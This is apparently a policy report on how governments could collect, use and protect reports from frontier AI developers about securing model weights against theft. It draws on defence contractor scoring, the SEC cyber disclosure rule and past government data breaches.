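Reports could help an intelligence agency warn only the frontier developers affected by a threat. For example, the agency might learn that foreign hackers have found a way into one brand of network equipment. It could warn every developer without using the reports, but hackers who hear of the warning may work out how the agency found them. When the warning is sensitive for this reason, the agency would want to tell only the companies that use the equipment.

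Kolt and colleagues propose lists that would let officials find those companies quickly. Developers would tell only the government who their cloud providers are, where their training data centres are, and what hardware and software they train with. They would also list known flaws in these products and explain why they still use the products. Reports of break-ins that reached the weights would also go to other developers, but only to those that contribute reports of their own, so that no company could learn from its rivals' break-ins while hiding its own.

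Governments need no new power over developers to give warnings, because a company that hears that spies are coming has every reason to listen.

### Deciding whom to help

Governments have few experts who know how foreign spies work, and sending them to the developer with the worst security won't always prevent the most harm. If developer A has a 10% chance of losing its weights this year and the theft would do $20 billion of damage, the expected damage is $2 billion. If developer B has a 30% chance but the theft of its weaker model would do only $2 billion of damage, the expected damage is $600 million. The experts should probably start with A, even though B's weights are more likely to be stolen. Officials therefore need to know both how each developer guards its models and what those models can do, including the unreleased ones.

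Nobody can estimate these figures precisely, so someone competent has to read the reports and judge them. Kolt and colleagues want any government body that receives the information to be able to keep it secret, understand it, act on it, and stay independent. They say governments would have to develop this combination of abilities, and suggest sending different kinds of information to different agencies.

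The amount of reading is manageable. The Commerce Department expected at most 15 companies to report, which would mean 60 reports a year if they all reported quarterly. If two analysts spent two weeks on each report, the work would take 240 person-weeks, or about five full-time staff. Finding five people who understand both AI data centres and espionage would be harder.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *From Principles to Rules* that most expertise on frontier AI is inside the companies. They make a partial exception for security, because national security agencies have experience with state attackers that many companies lack. So a government that asks how weights are protected starts with more relevant knowledge than one that asks how to test a model for dangerous abilities.

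### What defence contractors' scores were worth

A defence ministry choosing an AI model needs to know who could have tampered with the weights, since sabotage could matter more to it than theft. It also has power over the developer because it can refuse to buy the model.

The Pentagon has years of experience asking suppliers about their security. Contractors that handle certain sensitive but unclassified information score themselves against 110 security controls, with a top score of 110, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*.

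In 2021 a contractor called MORSE gave itself a score of 104 out of 110. In July 2022 a consultant it had hired calculated the score as −142, but MORSE didn't correct its entry until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena (Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* gives these dates). The consultant found that 78% of the 110 required measures, or about 86, were missing. MORSE lost 252 points for these, nearly three per measure, which is how its score fell below zero.

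MORSE settled with the Justice Department for $4.6 million, though the settlement doesn't indicate any breach (Foley & Lardner, 2025). So a false report can be expensive even if no one has broken in. But if the Pentagon had used the scores to decide which contractors needed help, MORSE's false score would have put it near the bottom of the list.

One bad case can't show how common such errors are, because prosecutors choose bad cases to pursue. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ’s Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts this as the ninth cybersecurity settlement under an initiative that began in 2021. Nine settlements is very few among thousands of contractors, which could mean that most report honestly or that the government rarely catches those who don't.

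Contractors themselves have become less confident in their scores. MeriTalk (2026) describes a survey of 302 contractors in which the average score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share who were extremely or very confident in their own score fell from 89% to 65%. Some may be inflating their scores, or they may have looked harder at their systems and found how much they didn't know. The consultancy ITG writes that the Pentagon's own method assigns only low confidence to self-assessed scores.

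Checking every defence contractor is difficult because there are so many. For a 2019 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General chose 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth $1 million or more, and assessed the security controls of nine. The Pentagon is now introducing a certification programme, CMMC, whose second phase is supposed to add independent assessments. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found that the plans covered six of seven elements of a good strategy, but that the Pentagon had not systematically assessed outside factors that could hold the programme back, such as its reliance on private assessors. Checking would be easier in a frontier AI scheme, because a government could inspect all 15 developers.

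The MORSE case could also discourage companies from looking for problems. MORSE paid for the assessment that later became part of the case against it, so another company might decide it is safer not to hire a consultant. Kolt and colleagues raise the same worry about safety tests, and suggest legally protecting companies that report while penalizing negligent or deliberate misreporting. For example, a law could protect any developer that reported a bad finding within 30 days. MORSE would still have been liable under that law because it took about 11 months to report.

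### Does the paperwork get in the way?

Reporting takes security engineers' time away from security, but the amount seems small. The Commerce Department's estimate works out to about 333 hours a year for each of 15 companies. RAND suggests a security team of at least two dozen people for SL3. Two dozen people work roughly 48,000 hours a year, so reporting would take about 0.7% of their time. Even if the department's estimate were ten times too low, reporting would take about 7%.

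Reporting requirements could lead companies to focus on improving their answers instead of their security. Schuett and colleagues warn that very specific rules can lead to box-ticking. If developers must report what share of checkpoints is encrypted, one may rush to encrypt the last three so that it can report 100%, without examining why 60 people can read them.

They still favour specific reporting requirements, because what governments need to know is fairly clear and companies may not want to share it. For the security measures themselves, they recommend something between a broad principle and a detailed rule. A government could do both by asking a company exactly who holds each copy of the weights and its key, while leaving the company some freedom in how it protects them.

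### Why a company might spend too little

Even a company that understands its weaknesses may have little reason to fix them, because other people would suffer much of the harm from a theft. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI, makes this argument about large-scale AI risks in general.

In this invented example, a theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion. A security measure that costs $300 million a year would cut the annual chance of theft from 10% to 5%.

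| | Loss if the theft happens | Expected saving per year | Worth $300 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer alone | $2 billion | $100 million | No |
| Everyone, including the developer | $22 billion | $1.1 billion | Yes |

Making the developer pay for all the damage would help, but only up to what it can afford. A developer with $5 billion can lose no more than that, so the measure saves it an expected $250 million a year, which is still less than the measure costs. The biggest developers could pay $22 billion, but not the cost of a pandemic. Schuett and colleagues also note that the harm from frontier AI might exceed what developers could pay. Victims would also have to prove that a stolen copy caused their losses.

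Weights are valuable property, so a company already has a strong reason to guard them against thefts that would hurt its own business. If the developer in the example stood to lose $7 billion of its own, the measure would save it $350 million a year, and it would buy the measure without being asked. But its own losses depend on who the thief is. A competitor that steals the model may take its customers, whereas a foreign army that uses the model to design weapons may never reduce its sales. Companies are therefore most likely to spend too little on stopping the thieves that governments fear most.

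Officials can learn from a report that the developer hasn't bought the measure, but unless someone acts on the report, the developer would still save only $100 million a year by buying it. If the defence ministry refused to buy from developers without the measure, and its contract brought the developer $250 million a year in profit, the measure would be worth $350 million a year to the developer, which would then pay for it.

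### Turning reports into rules

Governments can also use reports to set minimum standards for all developers. Without reports, they could start from RAND's suggestions but would have to guess what companies already do and what it costs. If four of five developers report that two people approve every new copy of the weights, the fifth will struggle to argue that this is impractical. For this, officials need only totals, which are less sensitive than an inventory.

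Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a gradual route from reporting to regulation, in which companies first tell the government how they protect their weights. As models become more dangerous, the government turns these descriptions into stricter written requirements, perhaps based on RAND's security levels, and its intelligence agencies help companies reach SL4 and SL5. To enforce the requirements, the government allows only companies that accept oversight to accumulate enough advanced chips to train a frontier model.

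Controlling access to chips gives a government a lot of power over developers, because they keep needing new chips and few companies make them. It has less effect on a developer that already has a large stock and a finished model worth stealing. Belfield's plan also starts from a federal reporting duty. Biden's order imposed one when Belfield wrote, but the United States has lacked one since the order was revoked.

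*Certified Safe* would give the government a veto much earlier. A new federal agency, modelled mainly on the one that certifies aircraft, would have to authorise any training run of more than 10^26 operations before it began. The developer would submit the model's design, a training timetable, its safety measures and the sites where it planned to train and store the model. It would also predict what the model could do at several points during training. The agency would certify each data centre according to the strongest attacker the site could resist, and more capable models would need more secure sites. A board that included independent experts would check the application and would have broad powers to inspect and demand information.

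The approval has to come before training because a thief can steal a model before its release. If the check happened only at launch, the checkpoints saved during training would already have been exposed to theft for months.

A developer might understate how capable it expects a model to be so that it can use a cheaper site. To discourage this, *Certified Safe* relies partly on the threat of a pause or closer scrutiny if the model turns out more capable than predicted. The prospect of pausing a training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars should deter most companies, if somebody tests the model during training and reports the results honestly.

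It is less clear what the agency should do if no site is secure enough. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company met even SL3. If the agency had existed then and required SL4, it would have had to either lower its standard or stop every frontier developer from training new models. With earlier reports, the agency could have seen the gap in time to set a deadline that companies could meet.

Governments can use the information to give companies warnings and free expert help, which most companies would probably accept voluntarily. Minimum standards are different, because a company can ignore them if they cost too much and nobody enforces them. Critics who say that knowledge changes nothing without the power to compel are mostly right about such standards.

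### A theft in progress

Wasil and colleagues describe a hypothetical emergency to show how much a report would help. An American developer has built a very powerful model and plans to pause development for several months to work on safeguards. US intelligence sees signs that foreign states know about the model and may try to steal it. Then someone inside the company apparently helps one of these states take the weights, and it uses the model, without proper safeguards, to build stronger ones.

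The following timetable for the theft is invented. At 8 p.m. on a Friday, the thief starts transferring a compressed copy of the model, 0.5 terabytes in size, over a connection of 100 megabits a second. The transfer will take about 11 hours. At midnight, an intelligence agency learns that a model is leaving a particular data centre, but not whose model it is.

| Hours since the start | Without a report on file | With a report on file |
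|---|---|---|
| 4 | The agency learns of the theft | The agency learns of the theft |
| 5 | Officials ask the data centre's owner whose models it holds | The inventory gives the developer's name and two emergency contacts |
| 6 | The owner is looking for its lawyer | The developer cuts the connection; the thief has 270 gigabytes, or 54% |
| 9 | The owner names the developer, and officials look for someone to call | The developer has suspended the 14 people who could read this copy and is checking the others |
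| 11 | The thief has the whole copy | The investigation continues |
| 12 | The developer cuts the connection | The investigation continues |

The report saves six hours and prevents the thief from getting the whole file. But losing 54% of it could still be serious, since even a quarter of the weights might be dangerous for some designs.

The result also depends on the speed of the connection. The report affects whether the thief gets the whole file only at speeds between about 93 and 185 megabits a second. At higher speeds he finishes before the sixth hour, too early for the report to help stop him, and at lower speeds he is still copying in the twelfth hour, so officials can stop him without it.

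Most of the six hours come from knowing whom to call, and that information would fit on one page. Wasil and colleagues recommend emergency plans with contact details for AI companies, computing providers and security officials, and regular drills to test them. In a drill, officials might discover that nobody answers the developer's emergency number on a Friday night. Each company should have two contacts, because one of them could be involved in the theft.

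The plans would also have to cover what happens inside the government. Wasil and colleagues worry that a junior official who receives the warning may not know whom to tell, or that a senior one may not see why it is urgent. Whoever receives the warning also has to know that the report exists in order to use it.

A report would help much more in the weeks before the theft. In the scenario, the government has signs of a planned attack. If it also has the inventory, it can ask the developer that week to revoke access for most of the 60 people who can read the checkpoints, and to limit how much data can leave the site. Without the inventory, it would have to spend some of that time finding out where the copies are. Wasil and colleagues also suggest locking down the data centre, negotiating with the suspected attacker, or disrupting its hackers before they strike. They mostly emphasize prevention,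 because a government has few options once someone has taken the weights.

The lockdown needs the developer's consent or a law allowing the government to order it. This developer would probably agree, since it is already worried enough to stop work on the model. Another company might refuse if a lockdown would delay a launch, and without such a law the government could not fix the problem, even though it knew exactly what was wrong.

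### How far could a rival catch up?

Officials may also want to know what a rival country would gain from a theft, so they can decide how much to spend on preventing one. *Certified Safe* treats having the weights as equivalent to having trained the model. That is roughly true on the day of the theft if the thief has enough chips, but it becomes less true with each new version the developer trains.

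To estimate how much a rival would gain from stealing a model, officials need to know the dates and abilities of the developer's models more than how they are protected. Suppose a rival is 12 months behind a developer whose best public model is six months old and whose best internal model is one month old. Stealing the public model would leave the rival six months behind, while stealing the internal one would leave it only one month behind. Officials would therefore greatly underestimate the possible loss if they relied on an inventory that left out unreleased models.

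How long the rival stays close depends on whether it has the chips and researchers to use the stolen model to build better ones. A developer can't report that, so the government would have to learn it from export records and its own intelligence services.

With a reasonable estimate, a government could tighten controls on chip exports, or send its security experts to the developer whose internal model would help a rival most. After a theft, it would also want to know which version the thief had. If that model was good at finding flaws in software, the government could ask the developer to use it to check the software in the country's power grids and hospitals, and try to fix any flaws before the thief used them.

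## Does publishing security details help thieves?

An intelligence agency can use a developer's inventory to warn the developer about spies even if no one else reads it. Publishing security details therefore needs a separate justification, and two old rules about secrecy seem to conflict on whether to publish them.

In the 19th century the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Designs leak because armies lose equipment and employees change jobs, and a leaked design can take years to replace, while a key can be replaced in minutes. Computer security experts adopted the principle and often add that outsiders who can study a system will find flaws its designers missed. The military rule, by contrast, is to tell an enemy nothing, in case the information helps him.

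The two rules conflict less than they seem to. Kerckhoffs's principle is about how to design a system and doesn't require anyone to publish the design. A developer could build protections that would work even against a thief who had read the whole design, and still keep the design secret.

### Swire's model

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a mailing-list announcement, the American law professor Peter Swire contrasted the slogan that there is no security through obscurity with the wartime warning that "loose lips sink ships". In the paper he was announcing, *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), he tried to work out when each rule is right. In his model, the answer depends on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders.

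In Swire's model, secrecy is less useful to the defender if people attack often, learn a lot from each attack, and share what they learn with other attackers. Disclosure is more useful if outsiders who examine the system can help improve it. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) calls the model "semi-mathematical" because Swire ranks the factors as high or low and gives no numbers.

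Suppose each attack has a 1% chance of revealing a hidden defence. An attacker who makes five attempts and learns nothing from others has about a 5% chance (1 − 0.99^5) of discovering it. If 100 attackers make five attempts each and share what they learn, that chance rises to more than 99% for all of them.

Popular software scores high on every factor. Anyone can get a copy, attack it at home as often as they like and post the results online, and many outsiders can find and report flaws. Hiding how the software works therefore achieves little. Swire thought secrecy was much more useful in surveillance, where the target may never find out how the eavesdropping works.

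Swire also concluded that computer security and physical security don't necessarily differ. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, replied that people notice when someone steals a chair, then asked, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" A theft of weights can also go unnoticed, so attackers can learn from every attempt, while the developer learns only from those it notices.

### Few attackers and no second chance

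Swire's factors concerning attackers mostly favour secrecy about how model weights are protected. Few groups can mount a serious attack on a frontier developer, they can't practise on the developer's live systems without risking detection, and an intelligence service has little reason to share its discoveries with rivals. Details of weight security may therefore stay secret longer than details of popular software's security.

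But developers protect weights partly with standard chips, network equipment and cloud services that many other organisations use, and skilled attackers may already have learned to defeat those elsewhere. Everyone who works with the weights, or did before leaving the company, also knows part of how they are protected. A hacker who gets into a company's internal messages, as one did at OpenAI in 2023, might learn more about its security from them than from any published framework.

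Theft of weights is also permanent. Nobody can restrict or monitor a stolen copy, and the same is true of the downloaded open models discussed in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026). When hackers exploit a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can issue a fix that protects everyone who installs it. An AI developer can also fix the flaw that let a thief in, but the fix protects only the weights the thief hasn't taken.

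The loss from a theft of model weights can't be reversed, which is a reason both to keep security details secret and to publish them. Published details could help a thief, but they could also let outsiders find flaws early, before a successful theft reveals them. The permanence of the loss doesn't show which effect is bigger.

### What changes the answer

The following numbers are invented. A developer that publishes nothing has a 10% chance of losing its weights this year. If it publishes a description of its security, thieves need less reconnaissance, which raises that chance by a fifth. Outside experts also read the description and report flaws, and fixing them lowers the chance by 15%. The description also shows that the developer's security is weaker than its rivals', so the developer spends more on it, which lowers the chance by another 10%.

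chance after publication = 10% × 1.20 × 0.85 × 0.90 = 9.2%

Publication helps slightly in this case. It would do more harm than good if saving thieves some reconnaissance raised their chance of success by more than about 31%, because 1 ÷ (0.85 × 0.90) is about 1.31.

Publishing the details would also do harm if the developer didn't respond, because a list of weaknesses that nobody intends to fix only helps thieves. The chance of theft would be 10.8% if the developer ignored the experts' reports but still spent more, and 12% if it did neither.

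A thief can use the description on the day it appears, but finding and fixing flaws takes months. Suppose the benefits arrive after half a year. The chance of theft is then 6% in the first half of the year instead of 5%, and 4.6% in the second half. This adds up to about 10.6% for the year, slightly higher than if the developer had published nothing. The developer could avoid the added risk in the first months by showing the description to outside reviewers and fixing what they find before publishing it.

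Publishing security details helps weaker thieves most. A criminal gang with no source inside the company might learn a lot from a public document, while a state that can bribe an employee or read the company's email would probably learn most of its contents anyway. A developer with good security should be able to stop the weaker thieves even if they have read the document.

No one knows how much publishing security details helps thieves. The real figure could be close to zero or well above 31%, partly because the details could be anything from one sentence to a wiring diagram.

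### Three grades of detail

Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, made a similar point against Swire. He thought it too simple to assume that disclosure means publishing every detail, because people who favour disclosure don't recommend that.

A limit on outgoing data, for example, can stretch a theft of weights from minutes to years. A developer could describe such a limit at three grades of detail:

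| Grade | What the developer might write | What the public learns | What a thief learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "We aim to notice intruders before they can copy our weights." | What the developer wants, but not what it does about it | Almost nothing |
| Type of control | "Hardware limits how much data can leave the network that holds our weights. No employee can change the limit alone." | That the developer claims a recognised protection, which an auditor could check | That copying the weights quickly over the network will probably fail |
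| Exact setting | "The limit is 10 gigabytes a year. An alarm goes off at 200 megabytes a day. Supplier Y makes the devices, and the backup site has no limit until March." | How strong the protection is, and where it is missing | How to avoid the alarm, which product to study, and which site to try first |

The public gains a lot from the second grade because it contains a claim that someone can check and that could turn out to be false. The third grade helps thieves most, so the second looks like the best default for publication, though the public can't tell from it whether a limit is strict or loose.

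The developer could safely publish the exact yearly limit, because knowing it wouldn't let a thief copy any faster. The alarm threshold is more sensitive, because a thief who knows it can stay below it, and the gap at the backup site is the most sensitive detail.

Kerckhoffs's principle suggests that a developer can publish any other detail if the protection would work just as well against a thief who knew that detail. Otherwise, the developer should share the detail only with people who need it and look for a protection that depends less on secrecy.

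By this standard, a developer can publish the kind of attacker it plans for, the security level of its worst-protected copy, the rule that two people must approve access, and the number of people who can copy the weights. A thief could learn from the last figure how many people he could try to bribe, but not who they are. Alarm thresholds, guards' schedules, the suppliers of critical equipment and unfixed flaws belong in a confidential report. Passwords and encryption keys shouldn't appear in any report.

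How easily the developer could change something after a leak also matters. It can rewrite the guards' schedule in a day, but moving a data centre takes months or years.

Details that are harmless alone can also help a thief when combined. A developer might mention that one supplier, which it doesn't name, makes all its devices for limiting outgoing data, and the supplier might name the developer as a customer in a press release. A thief who read both could work out which product to study. Whoever approves a new document should therefore compare it with everything already public, including job adverts and conference talks.

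### The SEC's rule for public companies

American stock market regulation provides some evidence. In 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring public companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cybersecurity risks. They must also disclose any "material" cyber incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important, within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule applies to Microsoft and Google's parent company, for example, but doesn't specifically require them to disclose anything about model weights.

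The proposal would have made companies disclose whether an incident was still going on, whether anyone had stolen or altered data, and whether the company had repaired the damage. It drew more than 150 comment letters, and some commenters warned that these disclosures would tip off the intruder, attract other hackers, and give them a "road map" for future attacks.

The SEC (2023) agreed that extensive disclosure could help attackers, and cut all three of these requirements. Companies must instead describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on their business. They may leave out technical details that would hinder their response.

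The SEC also shortened the annual description by removing questions about how companies prevent and detect attacks, how they would recover, and what they had changed after earlier incidents. Companies have to state whether they use outside security firms, but needn't name them. The SEC also replaced "policies and procedures" with the vaguer "processes", partly to keep out operational details that attackers could use. In terms of the three grades, these changes moved the rule away from exact settings and towards general descriptions.

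The SEC refused to let companies stay silent about a security incident until they had dealt with it. It accepted that disclosure might sometimes tip off an attacker, but thought investors' need for timely information justified the risk. A company may delay its report if the US Attorney General decides that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

SEC commissioner Peirce (2023) still thought the final version was dangerous. In *Harming Investors and Helping Hackers*, she argued that criminals could use the annual descriptions to work out which companies to attack and how. She thought extortionists could also learn from the incident reports what the company knew and how much ransom they could get.

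The SEC found no research showing that more detailed disclosures necessarily lead to more attacks. One study it cited found no statistically significant link between how specific a company's disclosures were and whether it later had an incident. In another, disclosures that discussed processes were less likely to be followed by a breach announcement than disclosures written in general language.

These studies don't show that publishing details is safe. Companies with good security have more to describe, and would probably have fewer breaches even if they described nothing. The SEC cautioned that the findings might not apply to its new rule, which requires more detail than before. The rule also makes the descriptions uniform, which might help attackers find the weakest companies. The SEC couldn't estimate how much more vulnerable the rule would make companies, because it had no data.

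Most of the evidence since 2023 is about what companies write in their disclosures. IT Brew's *SEC cyber rule brought more disclosures in first year* (2025) describes a review by the law firm Paul Hastings of 75 disclosures from 48 companies. Disclosed incidents had risen by 60%, but the disclosures contained little detail. The increase doesn't show that publication caused more attacks, because the rule was meant to make companies disclose incidents they might otherwise have kept secret.

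In *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure* (2026), Haapamäki and Sihvonen analysed 3,440 of the new annual descriptions and found that their quality varied. Some companies may have copied official wording. Peirce quotes academics who told the SEC that this had happened after its 2011 guidance, when companies' descriptions of cyber risk became more alike and closer to the SEC's text. Investors learn little from copied wording, though it doesn't help thieves.

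Many companies seem to have published too little to guide an attacker, so the rule has not really tested the critics' fear. Even a better test might not settle the question for weights, because the studies looked for patterns across many ordinary companies. A single theft by a spy seeking one particular model would hardly affect their averages.

The rule may also change soon. Petitioners have jointly asked the SEC to drop the incident reports, and the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) lists responses from manufacturers and consumer groups. The annual descriptions are part of Regulation S-K, a set of disclosure rules that the SEC is reviewing. Atkins said in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* that he wanted companies to disclose only material information. In November, the SEC appeared to be reviewing the regulation line by line, according to A&O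 Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026). If the SEC removes the descriptions, researchers will have only a few years of data.

### Thieves choose their targets

Publishing details of strong security might deter a criminal who only wants money, because he can find an easier victim. A spy whose government wants a particular model can't switch targets, so he is more likely to change his method, perhaps from hacking the network to bribing an employee. That change helps the developer if it is better at catching insiders than at stopping hackers, and hurts it if the reverse is true.

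Published security details deter a thief only if he believes them. A company with weak security could bluff, so an auditor's confirmation would deter more than the company's own claim. Publicity may also make fake copies of the weights more effective. A thief who knows that a developer plants them has to doubt every file he finds, as long as he can't tell which are fake.

Publication can also direct thieves to the weakest target. Suppose two developers have equally good models, and a thief has a 5% chance of stealing one and a 30% chance of stealing the other. If he doesn't know which developer is less secure and chooses at random, his average chance is 17.5%. If both publish accurate security levels, he picks the weaker developer and his chance rises to 30%. Publication would then make theft less likely only if it led the weaker developer to cut his chance below 17.5% before the attempt.

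Letting the weaker developer stay silent wouldn't necessarily protect it. If the stronger one advertises its security, thieves will guess that its silent rival is less secure. The SEC noted a similar inference when a commenter objected to making companies admit that they had no cybersecurity policies. It didn't require an explicit admission, but said that investors could infer the lack of policies from what a company left out.

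A better answer is to give the weaker developer time to improve before thieves can see its security level. A regulator could collect security levels in confidence now and publish them in a year, and the prospect of publication would push the developer to improve. If the improvements take much longer than a year, as reaching the top levels probably would, the regulator would have to wait or publish a less precise figure.

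### What redaction hides

If a cautious developer couldn't redact a document, it might write it vaguely from the start, and nobody outside the company would get the details. A redacted document can still be useful, because it commits the developer to the remaining claims, which others can check.

The objection to redaction, including in Anthropic's reports, is that readers can't tell whether it hides an alarm threshold or an admission that nobody has checked the backups for two years. In a later paper, quoted in Shostack + Friends Blog's *Swire on Disclosure, Redux*, Swire explains that an organisation's incentive to disclose depends on whether disclosure helps security and whether it benefits the organisation, and that these questions are largely independent. A developer may therefore withhold a fact that would not weaken security if published, because it would help a competitor or annoy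 customers, and cite security as the reason.

Bad security practice is often what a thief wants to know about, so the fact that a passage is embarrassing doesn't show whether the developer is justified in redacting it. The sentence "The backup site has no guards at weekends" would embarrass the developer and help a burglar, so redacting it could be both justified and self-serving.

The developer could remove that sentence but promise to publish it, with the date of the repair, once it has hired guards. An outside reviewer would see the full text and set a deadline of, say, 90 days. If the developer missed the deadline, the reviewer could allow more time so that an unrepaired weakness didn't automatically become public. The reviewer could disclose that the developer had asked for an extension without naming the site or the problem.

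Labels describing what was redacted, like those California's SB 53 requires, help a little. "Removed: the location of a backup" is more informative than a blank space. But a dishonest developer could mislabel a redaction, so someone who has read the full text needs to check the labels, as METR checked Anthropic's redactions in its pilot risk report.

The SEC's approach leaves companies less room to hide things. The SEC decided in advance which sensitive topics no company had to publish, so a company can't leave out other topics just because its own answer is bad. But a fixed list of topics can't cover every sensitive detail at every company. A law on weight security could require all developers to publish the same short list of facts, at the second grade of detail and without redactions, and let them redact a longer document. A developer that wanted to withhold something on the short list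 would have to ask the regulator first.

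## Is a confidential report safe in a government's hands?

If developers tell a government about their alarm thresholds and unfixed flaws, one agency could end up storing a description of every leading developer's defences. A spy who broke into that agency could study all those defences without breaking into any of the companies.

### Five files in one place

In this invented example, five developers each keep a file describing their own security, and each has a 2% chance a year of losing it to a thief. On average they lose 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 files a year, or one every ten years. All five then send a copy to an agency that has a 3% chance a year of losing every file it holds. The agency's copies add 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 to the expected loss, which rises from 0.1 files a year to 0.25.

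The agency is only slightly less secure than a single company, but it more than doubles the expected losses because it holds a second copy of every file from all five companies. Even if the agency were as secure as the companies, the expected losses would double.

The central store has a much larger effect on the chance of losing all five files in the same year. Without the store, that chance is 0.02^5, or about 1 in 310 million, if the companies' losses are independent. With the store, it is at least 3%. A thief who has all five files can also compare them and attack the weakest developer.

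A thief who steals a developer's file still has to steal the weights. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance a year of losing its weights, which rises to 12% if a thief has read its file. The central store then adds 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.003 expected thefts of weights a year. Reporting would make up for this if the government's warnings and advice cut each developer's chance by just 0.06 percentage points, to 9.94%. If the files were detailed enough to double a thief's chances, the cut would have to be 0.3 points.

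On these numbers, concentration is a weak argument against reporting itself, as long as officials do something useful with the reports, but a much stronger one against sending them details they don't use. The calculation assumes that stolen details go out of date within a year. A thief can use a data centre's layout until the company rebuilds, and three years of use would roughly triple the harm.

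### The chemical plants' security plans

The US government has already stored similar reports from high-risk chemical sites. Operators had to send their security plans to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, through an online system called the Chemical Security Assessment Tool. The plans covered fences, locks, types of alarm and cybersecurity controls, and separate vulnerability assessments gave the location of security features. A report on model weight security would contain much the same information.

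In January 2024 an intruder got into the system through a flawed Ivanti remote-access device. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* says he installed a hidden program on the device and used it several times over two days. Investigators found no sign that he had got beyond the device or taken any data. The files were encrypted, and the intruder's kind of access didn't reveal the keys. CISA still warned the plants that he might have seen their plans.

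This was probably a near miss, mainly because of the encryption. But the intruder got as far as he did only because the store was reachable from the internet, and a store of weight-security reports doesn't have to be. Officials could read those reports on computers with no outside connection. A developer would then have to deliver its report by hand or through a one-way link, and an analyst could not look anything up from home.

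CISA discovered the intrusion on 26 January but dated its letter to the plants 20 June, 146 days later (CISA, 2024). Operators could have learned something sooner from the news. The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* notes that its parent company's news service broke the story in March, when CISA confirmed that it had taken two systems offline. The European Code gives developers five days to report a theft of weights, and a reporting law could set the same deadline for the agency that holds their reports. The agency would then sometimes warn developers before it knew what had happened, and a developer might replace its keys and rearrange its guards unnecessarily.

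The system also still held personal details that CISA no longer needed. Plants had submitted them, some as far back as December 2015, so that CISA could vet people for terrorist ties, but Congress had let the chemical security programme's legal authority lapse in July 2023, six months before the intrusion.

A law could make an agency delete reports after, say, two quarters. The FBI already has to destroy identifying records of approved gun buyers within 24 hours of the background check. Deleting reports early makes it harder to prove that a company lied, because the false report may be gone by the time the truth comes out. MORSE, the defence contractor with the false score, didn't correct it for almost a year after learning it was wrong. So the agency could keep each developer's security level and a signed statement that the report was accurate, and delete the rest.

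Collecting less information can also make it harder to warn people after a breach. CISA had no authority to collect addresses for the people it vetted, so it couldn't write to them and had to ask the plants to pass on the warning.

### A key to the Commerce Department's mail

The other American precedent is a breach of the Commerce Department, which includes BIS and would have received the reports on model weights. In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government got into mailboxes at 22 organisations, including the department. They reached the official and personal mailboxes of Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

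The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, and they used it to forge proof that they had already logged in. A second flaw in Microsoft's systems let them use the key to open essentially any mailbox on its hosted email service, anywhere in the world. Strong passwords at the Commerce Department would have made no difference. The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion, in a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid extra. When the Cyber Safety Review Board published its findings, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

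Less than six months later, BIS proposed that developers email their quarterly notices. Developers might have sent their answers about weights another way, but a spy could learn from the notices alone when each developer planned its next big training run, and so when there would be new weights to steal.

In the Federal Register, BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. The trade associations' objections suggest that BIS would have done better to settle this question before choosing email for the notices.

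A government could encrypt each developer's file with its own key and keep the five keys in different places. If each file still has a 3% chance of being stolen each year, the expected loss stays at 0.15 files a year. But the chance of losing all five at once falls from 3% to about 1 in 41 million, if the thefts are independent. The Microsoft case shows how easily they might not be, since one supplier's key opened hundreds of mailboxes that had nothing else in common. Separate keys also slow down an analyst who wants to find every developer that uses a particular device, because she has to open five files.

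### Test environments in Brussels

European officials may soon have access to an AI model, which is more valuable than descriptions of security measures. In 2026 OpenAI offered the European Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, named three bodies that might use it, including the AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency. A journalist asked what safeguards there would be, since access to such a model could end up in the wrong hands. Regnier promised the necessary precautions but gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

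By September the Commission was building its own secure test environments for advanced models, but it didn't give details of these either, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). The Commission has good reason not to publish its alarm settings, but it could name the security standard its test environments will meet and the kind of attacker they should stop, as it expects developers to do in their own reports.

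The risk depends mostly on what the Commission stores. If evaluators send questions to a model on the developer's own servers, a thief who breaks into the Commission gets a login that the developer can revoke. But under its new implementing rules, the Commission may also demand access to the weights. If it copied five developers' weights into a store with a 3% chance each year of having everything stolen, it would add 0.15 expected thefts of weights a year, 50 times as many as the store of reports in the first example. Evaluators could avoid this by testing the weights on the developer's premises, but the developer could then watch the tests more easily.

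### What secrecy laws protect

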